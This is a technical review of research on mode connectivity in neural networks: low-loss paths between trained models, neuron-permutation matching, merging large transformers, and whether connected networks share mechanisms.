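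Theory supports this explanation in special cases. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019) that a low-loss path made of straight segments joins two networks if both keep a low loss when some of their neurons are switched off. They also cite proofs by Nguyen that low-loss settings form a single connected region in certain networks whose first hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples, though few practical networks are that wide. Crisostomi cautions that earlier results of this kind for networks with one hidden layer are not a general theorem for deep networks.

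### Generative and contrastive models

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* tested two kinds of model that are not image classifiers. One was a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step. The other was NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions through contrastive training. This training moves the representations of matching photographs and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. The researchers trained two networks of each kind from different random seeds, so each result is based on only one pair of networks.

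Their method moves from one network to the other in small steps. Each step shifts some of the layers a little towards the destination, rescales them to undo the shrinkage that comes from mixing weights, and retrains the network until its loss is back below a threshold. The layers start moving in stages. In the diffusion model, the outermost layers start first, and matching layers on the input and output sides move together. The process took 16,400 steps and 59 hours for the diffusion model, and 8,600 steps and 77 hours for NanoCLIP. For comparison, the researchers also ran the elastic band with 13 pivots.

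| Model | Measure | Step-by-step walk | Elastic band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Highest training loss | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion model | Highest test loss | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| NanoCLIP | Highest training loss | 0.09 | 6.69 |
| NanoCLIP | Lowest training accuracy | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The evidence for connectivity is good for NanoCLIP's training loss and weaker for the diffusion model. On the diffusion path, the test loss reaches 0.15 before ending near 0.04, so the loss stays low mainly on the images used to build the path. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures at each of 41 points along the path. The statistics of these pictures generally differed more from those of real photographs in the middle of the path than at its ends, although the training loss hardly changed.

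The walks stop short of their destinations. For the diffusion model, a straight line from the last step to the destination had a peak training loss of 0.038, slightly above the 0.034 reached earlier on the path. The network at the last step was nearly aligned with the destination network in every layer, so even a short line near a trained network can leave the region of lowest loss.

*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) went beyond classifiers a few months before *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, which describes itself as the first study to do so. The earlier study found flat, low-loss Bezier curves between networks that solve differential equations, even where the straight line between them had a high barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* left the trained-curve method out of its comparison, citing a claim by Tian and colleagues (2026)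 that the method's 2018 code contains an error. The curves found in the earlier study are some evidence that the method works even if that code is faulty.

### Networks from different optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that uses the slope of the loss to change the weights. Garipov and colleagues report that Gotmare and colleagues (2018) had already joined image networks trained with different optimisers, but neither group asked whether each optimiser has its own region. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for AdamW and Muon. AdamW, the standard choice for large networks, scales the step separately for every weight, while Muon, a newer rule, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole.

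The researchers trained small GPT-2-style language models, with about 30 or 50 million weights, on five collections of text. They trained each model on about 983 million tokens and repeated the runs with five random seeds. To join two models, they first aligned them with a version of Theus and colleagues' method and then trained a chain with one bend. They measured the line-based barrier on held-out text.

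| Pair | Barrier on straight line, after alignment | Barrier on chain, after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW and AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon and Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The bend removed more than four-fifths of the barrier on every text collection. All the pairs were aligned first, so these results do not show how much of the barrier a bend would remove without alignment.

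Loss also stayed low along a chain from an AdamW model to a Muon model. It was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and at most 3.55 at the five points reported between them. Zhang and colleagues tracked the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts with comparable strength. It rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end, but stayed about the same on paths between models trained with the same optimiser. Two regions with recognisably different weights can therefore be connected at low loss. On a kind of text absent from training, models on the path had lower loss than a linear interpolation between the losses of the two ends.

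Zhang and colleagues also prove that there can be a barrier that no path avoids. AdamW tends towards solutions in which no single weight is large, and Muon towards solutions in which no weight matrix stretches any input very much. Limiting the size of the weights gives one set of zero-loss solutions, and limiting the stretch gives another. In a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, each set is connected. For a network with only two hidden neurons, however, the researchers construct a dataset for which the two sets lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss region, and every path from one set to the other reaches a loss of at least ½. The proof concerns all solutions within the limits, whether or not an optimiser would find them.

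### From a path to the shape of the landscape

A path of low loss shows that no barrier between its two ends is unavoidable. Such a path does not always exist. For example, every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) has a peak loss of at least 1. The loss must also be measured at closely spaced points, because it can rise between them. In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017), an elastic band through a 136-dimensional space had low-loss pivots but much higher losses on the straight segments between them. For NanoCLIP, the researchers checked 20 points between each pair of successive steps and found that the maximum training loss rose by less than 5.3 per cent.

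Failing to find a low-loss path is much weaker evidence than finding one. On NanoCLIP, the elastic band method's path between two networks reached a loss of 6.69, but another method found a path between the same two networks whose loss peaked at 0.09.

Draxler and colleagues go further and conjecture that all low-loss settings of a network form one connected region. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) makes a similar conjecture for networks that add numbers modulo 97, after ten repetitions in which the loss on the path stayed below 0.0015. Repeatedly finding low-loss paths is good evidence about the networks that training usually reaches, but not about other low-loss networks. For example, if every training run of the two-weight network started with positive weights and took small steps, all of them would end on the positive branch. A researcher could then join any pair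 of trained networks without discovering the other branch.

These paths are even weaker evidence that the loss landscape is simple. A path with one bend has a simple shape, but the bend has as many adjustable parameters as the whole network. Garipov and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through three independently trained networks and found three isolated regions of low loss. On a plane through two of the same networks and a trained bend, they found a low-loss valley joining the two. Both planes are slices of the same landscape, but the second was selected by training the bend to keep the loss low along the path.

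Skorokhodov and Burtsev used optimisation to find two-dimensional slices of popular networks' loss surfaces that show arbitrary pictures. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, then proved that the loss surface of any sufficiently large network contains every smooth low-dimensional pattern, whatever the dataset. The theorem does not explain mode connectivity, because it does not guarantee a pattern that passes through two given trained networks. But it does mean that a tidy picture on an optimised slice is poor evidence about the loss surface around it.

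The evidence does not establish the common picture of a low-loss tunnel between two networks. *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019) describes an artificial landscape whose low-loss region consists of wedges extending in many directions. The researchers built low-loss paths through it in the same way as in real networks. When they moved away from a low-loss point in random directions, the loss rose at about the same rate in each direction, as it would inside a tunnel.

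## Barriers that disappear when neurons are matched

The order of the neurons in a layer does not affect what a network computes, but it does affect the result of averaging two networks' weights. Part of the barrier between two trained networks may therefore come from pairing the wrong neurons. To find out how much, researchers reorder one network's neurons to match the other's and measure the barrier again.

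### Two neurons in a different order

Let relu(x) be the earlier function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x, written |x|, as

relu(x) + relu(−x)

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons computes |x| if its incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, which is a different point in parameter space but the same function. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line between the two points, the output is |1 − 2t| × |x|. At the midpoint, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. With inputs of 1 and −1, |x| as the target and mean squared error as the loss, the barrier is 1. Swapping the second network's neurons back makes the two sets of weights identical, so the barrier disappears.

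The same operation works in a layer of any size. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. Replacing a layer's weights W₁ and biases b₁ with PW₁ and Pb₁ reorders its neurons, and replacing the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ keeps the network's output the same. A layer of n neurons has 1 × 2 × … × n possible orders, which is more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ for 512 neurons.

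### The conjecture

Two training runs that start from different random weights have no reason to put similar neurons in the same positions. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, this accounts for the barriers between solutions found by stochastic gradient descent. In simplified notation, their formal conjecture is that above some width there is a set S of solutions with two properties:

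- Training ends in S with high probability.
- Every network a in S has a reordering Q(a) such that the line-based barrier between the reordered a and any network b in S is approximately zero.

Most later work uses a looser version. Ito and colleagues state informally that, given two sufficiently wide models, some reordering of one will with high probability make the barrier between them sufficiently small. This reordering can depend on both networks, whereas in the formal conjecture it depends only on a. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that researchers often misquote the formal conjecture as the looser one.

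The formal conjecture implies that sufficiently wide networks need no matching at all if S also contains every reordered copy of its members. This assumption is plausible because random starting weights favour no particular order. For any a and b in S, applying a's reordering Q(a) to b gives another member of S, so there is almost no barrier between this reordered b and the reordered a. Undoing the reordering in both networks doesn't change the barrier, so there was almost no barrier between a and b in their original order either.

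To support their idea, Entezari and colleagues proved that two random, untrained networks with one hidden layer can, with high probability, be joined in this way if they are wide enough. They also found that the barriers between reordered copies of one trained network were about as high as those between independently trained networks. This would be expected if independent solutions were roughly reordered copies of each other, but it does not show that a good reordering exists for any particular pair.

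### Matching by weights and by activations

Nobody can try every order, so researchers need a faster way to find a good one. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2023), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave three methods. Their weight matching needs no data:

1. Leave network a as it is and start with network b in its original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and score every pair of neurons, one from a and one from b. The score is the sum of the products of their incoming weights plus the sum of the products of their outgoing weights.
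3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in a time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.
4. Reorder that layer of b, go on to another layer, and repeat until the orders stop changing.

In the |x| example, the first neuron of one version scores 0 with the first neuron of the other and 2 with the second, so the method swaps them. Reordering does not change the size of b's weights, so the highest total score also gives the shortest straight-line distance between the two networks. The method solves each layer's assignment exactly, but the best order for one layer depends on the orders of the neighbouring layers. Finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known, and the procedure can stop at a match that is worse than the best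 one.

Activation matching compares what the neurons do:

1. Run both networks on the same training examples and record every neuron's activations.
2. In each layer, measure how much the activations of each neuron in a differ from those of each neuron in b.
3. Solve the assignment problem for the pairing with the smallest total difference.

The third method starts from the weight-matching solution and adjusts the order to lower the loss of a mixture of the two networks.

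Sharma and colleagues tested activation matching and weight matching on VGG-16 image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Matching reduced the error barrier from around 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8. Activation matching was generally more reliable. Weight matching did as well on wide, fully trained networks, but it failed on networks from roughly the first 80 of 150 passes through the training data. Removing the smallest weights did not affect weight matching, but removing weights at random did, so it seems to depend on large weights, which appear late in training.

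Matching also needed unusually wide networks. According to Ito and colleagues, Ainsworth and colleagues had to widen VGG-16 to 4 times and ResNet-20 to 32 times its usual width to reduce the barrier sufficiently on CIFAR-10. These experiments therefore support the looser conjecture for some wide image networks, but provide little evidence about networks of ordinary size.

### Further symmetries of transformers

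In transformers, other changes besides reordering neurons can leave the output of each part unchanged. Theus and colleagues describe these changes and how to choose among them.

| Part | Changes that leave the output the same | How to match two models |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | Reordering its neurons | Weight matching, one layer at a time |
| Set of attention heads | Reordering the heads, or splitting one into weighted shares | Assignment problem that compares what the heads compute |
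| Inside one head | Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and its partner by the inverse | Compare only the product of the two matrices |
| Residual stream | One rotation or reflection, shared by all layers | Find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the weights |

An attention head is one of several units in an attention layer that work in parallel. Its query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Only the product of each pair affects the result, as in the earlier two-weight network, where doubling one weight and halving the other left the output unchanged.

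The residual stream can be rotated because the only non-linear step acting directly on it is normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector according to its length, and rotation doesn't change that length. (Some transformers also subtract the vector's mean, but a researcher can move that step into the neighbouring weights.) The model's output stays the same if every layer that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every layer that reads from it undoes the rotation. All layers must use the same rotation because they share the stream.

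Theus and colleagues started from weight matching and refined the alignment by training. They repeatedly mixed the two models at a random t between 0.4 and 0.6, measured the mixture's loss on training data, and adjusted the alignment to lower it. They tested this on small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and on a pair of small GPT-2-style language models. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

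| Matching | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| By activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| By weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Training hardly changed the neuron and head orders that weight matching had found. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream. Reordering alone left a substantial barrier in these models, so the original conjecture does not hold for them at this width. A broader version that allows all the symmetries fits the vision models well but the language models less well, since a barrier of 0.41 still raises perplexity by about half.

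Training an alignment is a more limited search than training the bend of a curve, because an alignment only chooses among equivalent copies of the endpoint networks. For the vision models, the rotation still has about 33,000 free parameters, which is enough to fit the mixtures to the training data to some extent, so it matters that Theus and colleagues measured the barriers on other data.

The method also works to some extent on models of different widths. Theus and colleagues expanded a vision transformer with a 256-entry stream to match one with 512 entries, without changing the function it computes. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and they found zero-barrier mixtures only by weighting the larger model more heavily.

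### Pretrained models with billions of weights

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applies trained matching to published models. The method keeps the neuron and head orders from weight matching and trains the rotation of the residual stream, an overall scale, and the invertible matrices inside the heads. It adjusts both models rather than one, which lowers the barriers. The researchers prove that any such pair of adjustments is equivalent to adjusting a single model, so the improvement must come from an easier search rather than a larger set of possible adjustments.

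| Pair | Barrier before | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 0.66 |

In each Pythia pair, one language model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version of it without duplicates. The two Hugging Face models trained on different collections. The language models' barriers are mean-based and were measured on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Weight matching by itself barely helped, and for the Pythia pair with 1 billion weights it raised the barrier slightly, from 4.60 to 4.75.

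These barriers probably make the models look better connected than they are. The alignment was trained on WikiText, and the barrier was measured on held-out WikiText. In the largest Pythia pair, perplexity is about 13 at each end, drops to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line, and rises to 15.7 at the midpoint. The alignment preserves the functions of the two end models, so it cannot improve them, but the mixtures apparently adapt to this kind of text. The rise in loss is 0.18 when measured from the average of the ends, but would be 0.48 if measured from the lowest loss on the line.

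The mixtures also do worse than the original models on other tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia model with 1 billion weights got 84 per cent right, an unmatched mixture 36 per cent, and a matched one 64 per cent. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two solutions to an everyday problem, the matched mixture scored 56 per cent, compared with 71 for the original model and 50 for guessing. For ViT-Large, the worst matched mixture labelled 69 per cent of images correctly, compared with 86 and 83 per cent for the models at the ends of the path.

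Matching therefore removes most of the loss barrier between some large pretrained models, but much less of the damage to their abilities. OLMo has a much higher barrier than Pythia even though the two largest pairs have similar numbers of weights, so size does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training may be responsible.

### Mixtures of experts

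A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each input. The layer adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by a softmax of their scores. In the dense version every expert contributes, and in the sparse version only the few with the highest scores do.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that, apart from special cases, the gate has only two symmetries: reordering the experts together with their gate weights, and adding the same amount to every expert's gate weights. The second does not affect the barrier, because at every point on the line the softmax cancels anything added equally to all scores. The proof does not cover gates that choose a single expert, which have further symmetries.

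This leaves two things to match, the order of the experts and the order of the neurons inside each one. Tran and colleagues first pair the experts by comparing either their gate weights or a summary of their internal weights that does not depend on neuron order. They then apply ordinary weight matching inside each pair. With four experts there are only 24 orders, so they could try them all. On average, their method chose an order that ranked between second and fifth, with a barrier close to the best order's.

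Tran and colleagues report the barriers after matching relative to those before. If the ratios are percentages, those for dense layers in small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 average between 4 and 11, so matching removed roughly 90% of the barrier or more. The models shared most of their weights, however, because each was made by inserting new mixture-of-experts layers into the same trained transformer and training only those layers, from different random seeds. The results show that matching works for the inserted layers, but not whether it would work for two mixture-of-experts models trained separately from the start.

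### One reordering for a pair or for a whole set

All the results so far concern pairs. Sharma and colleagues separate three claims that researchers had often run together:

- **Weak connectivity.** For every two networks a and b in a set, some reordering of b removes the barrier to a. Each pair can have its own reordering.
- **Simultaneous weak connectivity.** For two sequences of networks, such as the stages of two training runs, a single reordering removes the barrier at every stage.
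- **Strong connectivity.** Each network in a set has one reordering, and once all the networks are in their new order, there is no barrier between any two of them.

Suppose that reordering the neurons in networks b and c removes the barrier between each of them and network a. Under weak connectivity, there can still be a barrier between the reordered b and the reordered c. Strong connectivity rules this out. It would put all the reordered networks in one low-loss region, so a researcher could average any number of them.

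To test the strong claim, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, matched two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when they matched the two directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds at very large widths, and the result is compatible with that, but so far there is little evidence for it. Failing to find a good match is weak evidence against any of the three claims, because a better algorithm might find one, although networks that use different mechanisms may not have one.

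The evidence for the simultaneous claim is better. A reordering computed at the end of training also removed most of the barrier between the two VGG-16 networks at earlier stages. It also worked for other networks that had branched off from the same training runs after the point of stability. Sharma and colleagues then used it to transfer a lottery ticket. They took the pattern of weights that pruning had kept in one network, applied it to the other after reordering, and retrained. The second network reached full accuracy with about 7 per cent of its weights, but the transferred pattern did not work without the reordering. The reordering therefore captures something about the two networks that lasts through training and pruning.

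### Width without matching

There may be no reordering of neurons that removes the barrier, even between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks each compute |x| with three neurons, one more than they need. The first splits relu(x) between two neurons with outgoing weights of ½, and the second splits relu(−x) in the same way. The first network then has two neurons for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, while the second has one for positive inputs and two for negative inputs. Any one-to-one pairing therefore matches at least one positive-input neuron with a negative-input neuron. With the best pairing, the midpoint network computes ¾|x|, and the barrier is 1/16. The spare-neuron manoeuvre described earlier still joins the two networks by a curved path of zero loss.

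Extra neurons can therefore hinder an exact match, although in practice barriers after matching shrink as networks get wider. Researchers had usually explained this by the larger number of possible neuron orders, which makes a good one more likely to exist. Ito and colleagues challenge this explanation with the very wide networks described earlier, whose barriers nearly disappeared without any matching once the researchers corrected the mixtures' confidence. Putting the neurons in a random order before averaging did not make the results worse. Weight matching gave a higher average barrier in three of their four settings. For ResNet-20, the loss barrier was 0.17 with matching and 0.09 without, although the results varied a lot between the three pairs they averaged.

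A small calculation helps to explain how this can happen. Let z and z′ be the activations of the two networks at one layer, and let W and W′ be their next weight matrices. If the midpoint network's activations at that layer are the average of z and z′, its next layer computes

¼(Wz + W′z′ + Wz′ + W′z)

before the non-linear function. If the neurons match perfectly, all four terms are equal, and the result is the same as in either original network. The last two terms apply one network's weights to the other's activations. Ito and colleagues found that in very wide networks these two terms almost vanish, because each weight matrix responds to only a few directions. What remains leads to the scaled-down sum of the two networks' outputs described earlier. Between these two extremes, the mixed terms are neither useful nor negligible, which can produce a barrier.

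At such widths the looser conjecture holds trivially, because the barrier is low even with the neurons in their original order. The results also fit the formal conjecture, which implies that sufficiently wide networks need no matching. But they undermine the usual interpretation of a low barrier, that the two networks have learned similar neurons in a different order. Two very wide networks can have a low barrier because their computations hardly interfere. Evidence for similar neurons has to come from narrower networks, where the barrier is high before matching and low afterwards.

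### Small gains near the ends

*BUMP* examines the best points on the line rather than the worst. The researchers trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and aligned them in 50 pairs by weight matching. At 16 times the usual width, a weighted average of 90 per cent one network and 10 per cent the other was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate on test images than the nearer network. Accuracy then fell towards the midpoint and rose to a second small peak near the other end.

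The gain is tiny but consistent, and it depends on matching. Without matching, the same mixtures were slightly less accurate than the original networks. Moving in a random direction, or adding suitable noise to the network's scores, did not produce the gain. When the researchers removed 95 per cent of the weights, the networks' accuracy fell from 94.5 to 74.6 per cent and the gain grew to about 1.5 points.

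The mixture does not seem to copy specific answers from the farther network. On average, it corrected about 60 of the nearer network's mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The farther network classified 41 of those images correctly, but an unrelated third network classified almost as many correctly, 39.

The conjecture only limits how far the loss rises, so small improvements near the ends are consistent with it. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that matched networks lie in a convex basin, because the loss along a straight line through such a basin cannot have two dips with higher values between them. The two peaks in *BUMP* are in accuracy, which can behave differently from loss. But the loss does have two dips on the line between the largest Pythia models, so at least that line does not run through a convex basin.

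## Whether connected networks compute in the same way

The loss measures how wrong a network's answers are, but not how the network arrives at them. Two image classifiers can be equally accurate even if one responds to the shape of a cow and the other to the grass behind it. Researchers have used the path between two networks to judge whether they share a mechanism. This relies on two separate inferences: that a barrier means the mechanisms differ, and that the absence of a barrier means they are the same.

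A network with two weights shows that the second inference can fail. Suppose the network returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data both inputs always equal the right answer, which is 1 or −1. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have zero loss, and so does every point (1 − t, t) on the line between them, because (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂ is still the right answer. But the first network uses only x₁ and the second only x₂. If a researcher sets x₂ to 1 or −1 at random and keeps x₁ as the right answer, the mean squared error along the line becomes 2t². It rises smoothly from 0 at the first network to 2 at the second, although the training loss has no barrier along the line.

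### Cues planted in images

To detect such a change in larger networks, a researcher needs data in which she can alter one feature and leave the others alone. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, planted artificial cues in three sets of images:

- In CIFAR-10, they added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depends on the class.
- In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second.
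- In a set called Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing, with one kind of clothing for each class.

A box cue is far easier to learn than the appearance of an aeroplane. Networks trained with a highly reliable cue relied only on it, while networks trained without cues ignored it.

The researchers then tested each network on four versions of the test images: with the cue, without it, with a cue chosen at random, and with the right cue on a randomly chosen picture. A network that depends on the cue does badly on the third version. On the fourth, it still gives the answer the cue indicates.

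Lubana and colleagues call a network invariant to a change in the data if the change does not raise its loss, and they call two networks mechanistically similar if both are invariant to the same changes. This definition covers which input features affect a network's answers, but not the internal computation that uses them. It also depends on which changes the researcher tests. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if the loss stays low along it on every altered version of the data, which is a much stronger requirement than ordinary mode connectivity.

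The researchers looked for paths between ResNet-18 networks trained with and without cues, and did the same for VGG-13. They easily found quadratic curves with low loss, but the straight lines had barriers, even after activation matching. The curves did not show mechanistic connectivity either. Each curve kept its accuracy on the kind of images used to train it but lost accuracy on altered images.

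Lubana and colleagues cite a theorem by Simsek and colleagues (2021) that guarantees a zero-loss path between any two zero-loss networks, under mild conditions on the non-linear function, if every layer has at least one more neuron than it needs. The guarantee holds whatever mechanisms the networks use, so a low-loss path between two networks is unsurprising and is not evidence that they share a mechanism.

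### Fine-tuning with and without a barrier

The barrier that remains after matching is harder to interpret. Matching often fails to remove the barrier between networks of ordinary width even when they trained on the same images, so the remaining barrier here could have little to do with cues. Fine-tuning gives a clearer test because the two networks share a starting point.

Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them on images without cues for 100 passes through the data. With small or medium training steps, the straight line between the original and fine-tuned networks had no barrier on images with cues, and the fine-tuned network still depended on the cue. With large steps, a barrier appeared and the network no longer depended on the cue. The same happened, even with small steps, if every image in the first stage had a cue. Such a network had learned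 nothing about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to produce a new mechanism.

In these experiments, a barrier and a change of mechanism appeared together. The researchers next tried to change the mechanism by creating a barrier. They took networks trained on 47,500 images, some with cues, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without cues, adding two terms to the loss:

- The barrier term picks a random point on the straight line back to the original network, usually near the middle, and pushes the loss there towards 1 on images with cues.
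- The invariance term compares images with and without cues and brings each class's average activations in the next-to-last layer closer together.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks originally trained with cues on 70 per cent of the images. Ordinary fine-tuning used medium steps.

| Images | Fine-tuning | No cue | Right cue | Random cue | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
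| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Invariance term only | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Barrier term only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both terms | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Invariance term only | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Barrier term only | 35.7 | 64.2 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
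| CIFAR-100 | Both terms | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the networks heavily dependent on the cue. On CIFAR-10, either extra term removed most of that dependence, so forcing a barrier was unnecessary. On CIFAR-100, the invariance term had almost no effect by itself, and the barrier term produced nearly all of the reduction. Even with both terms, the network followed the cue on 21 per cent of random pictures, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance.

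A barrier does not determine which mechanism replaces the old one. On Dominoes, the network fine-tuned with only the barrier term correctly labelled 75 per cent of images that had no cue, but only 28 per cent of images with the right cue, because it had learned to avoid the answer that the cue indicated. A network could also, in principle, satisfy the barrier term by reordering its neurons, which would leave its mechanism unchanged. Gradient descent evidently did not do this here, but because it is possible, a barrier alone does not prove that the mechanism is new.

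### The conjecture and the theorem

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no reordering of neurons removes the barrier between two trained networks, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they have different invariances. The three-neuron networks for |x| described earlier do not fit this rule, because they compute the same function but no reordering removes the barrier between them. However, they are an invented example, and the conjecture is about networks reached by training.

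The theorem in the same paper works in the opposite direction, starting from different mechanisms and concluding that there is a barrier. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose outgoing weights are all equal and positive. Each input has several features of differing complexity that predict the answer. For the simplest feature, a single threshold separates the two classes, while for a complex one the classes alternate in several bands. The theorem states that two networks relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected, however their neurons are reordered.

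The first step of the proof is to show that if two zero-loss networks are linearly connected, then for every training input, the same neurons must be active in both. Suppose a neuron receives 2 in one network and −4 in the other. Its outputs are 2 and 0, which average 1, but at the midpoint between the networks it receives −1 and outputs 0. Mixing the networks can only lower a neuron's output relative to the average, and since all the outgoing weights are positive, no other neuron can make up the shortfall. The second step is to argue that features of different complexity activate neurons on different shares of the inputs, so no reordering of the neurons can make the activation patterns match.

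In this restricted setting, the absence of a barrier is evidence that two networks use features of similar complexity, but not that they use the same feature. The two-weight network at the start of this section has no barrier because x₁ and x₂ are equally simple, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are an exception of this kind.

### Text classifiers that generalise differently

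A planted box is a crude stand-in for the shortcuts that networks find on their own, which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues had studied a year earlier in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They worked with copies of BERT, an early transformer from Google, that differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples and, for most tasks, in the random starting weights of the final layer.

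One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier can do well on the usual test, MNLI, by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails when the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first, as with "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". A diagnostic collection called HANS contains many such pairs.

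The researchers first took the five best and five worst classifiers on these pairs. Straight lines within each group had low loss on ordinary MNLI data, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier. To sort all the classifiers into groups, the researchers used a stricter measure called the convexity gap, which is the highest line-based barrier between any two points on the line, not only between its ends. For example, if the loss along a line goes 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, the ordinary barrier is zero, but the stretch between the two low points has a barrier of 0.2, so the convexity gap is at least 0.2.

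This gave two groups for each task, including MNLI. In QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions are duplicates, and in CoLA, it decides whether a sentence is acceptable English. The table gives group averages. F1 balances missed duplicates against false alarms, and the CoLA score measures the correlation between predicted and true labels.

| Test | Score | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
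| MNLI, ordinary | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, misleading word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, scrambled word order | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, same sources as training | Correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources | Correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the clearest. The best of the 12 classifiers in the smaller group got only about 16 per cent of the misleading pairs right. The larger group did better but still fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it "generalises" only in comparison with the smaller group. On another set of HANS pairs, which classifiers tend to get wrong if they rely on shared phrases, the smaller group tended to do better than the larger one. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses sentence structure, with shortcuts of its own, while the smaller group treats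 a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

The other tasks provide less evidence. On QQP, the groups differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, and this difference is smaller, relative to the spread within the groups, than the difference on the ordinary test. On CoLA, the smaller group contains only one of the 48 classifiers.

Several further results bear on whether the barriers reflect mechanisms:

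- Neuron matching within the attention heads left every neuron where it was, so the order of the neurons probably does not explain the barriers.
- Classifiers in the middle of a QQP group became more firmly part of it as fine-tuning went on, while some near the edge drifted to the other group.
- Training the new final layer first, and only then the whole network, shrank the barriers and the groups nearly disappeared. The random start of that layer may therefore help to decide which group a classifier joins.
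- Straight-line distance between the weights predicted performance on the misleading pairs very well too, so the barrier may not be the quantity that matters. In the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, by contrast, distance did not reveal whether there was a barrier.

Neither inference was reliable in this study. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. The barriers between its fine-tuned copies were about as high as BERT's, but the copies did not form clear groups, so a barrier did not reliably indicate a difference in strategy. In BERT's larger MNLI group, scores on the misleading pairs had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so classifiers without a large barrier between them could still behave quite differently.

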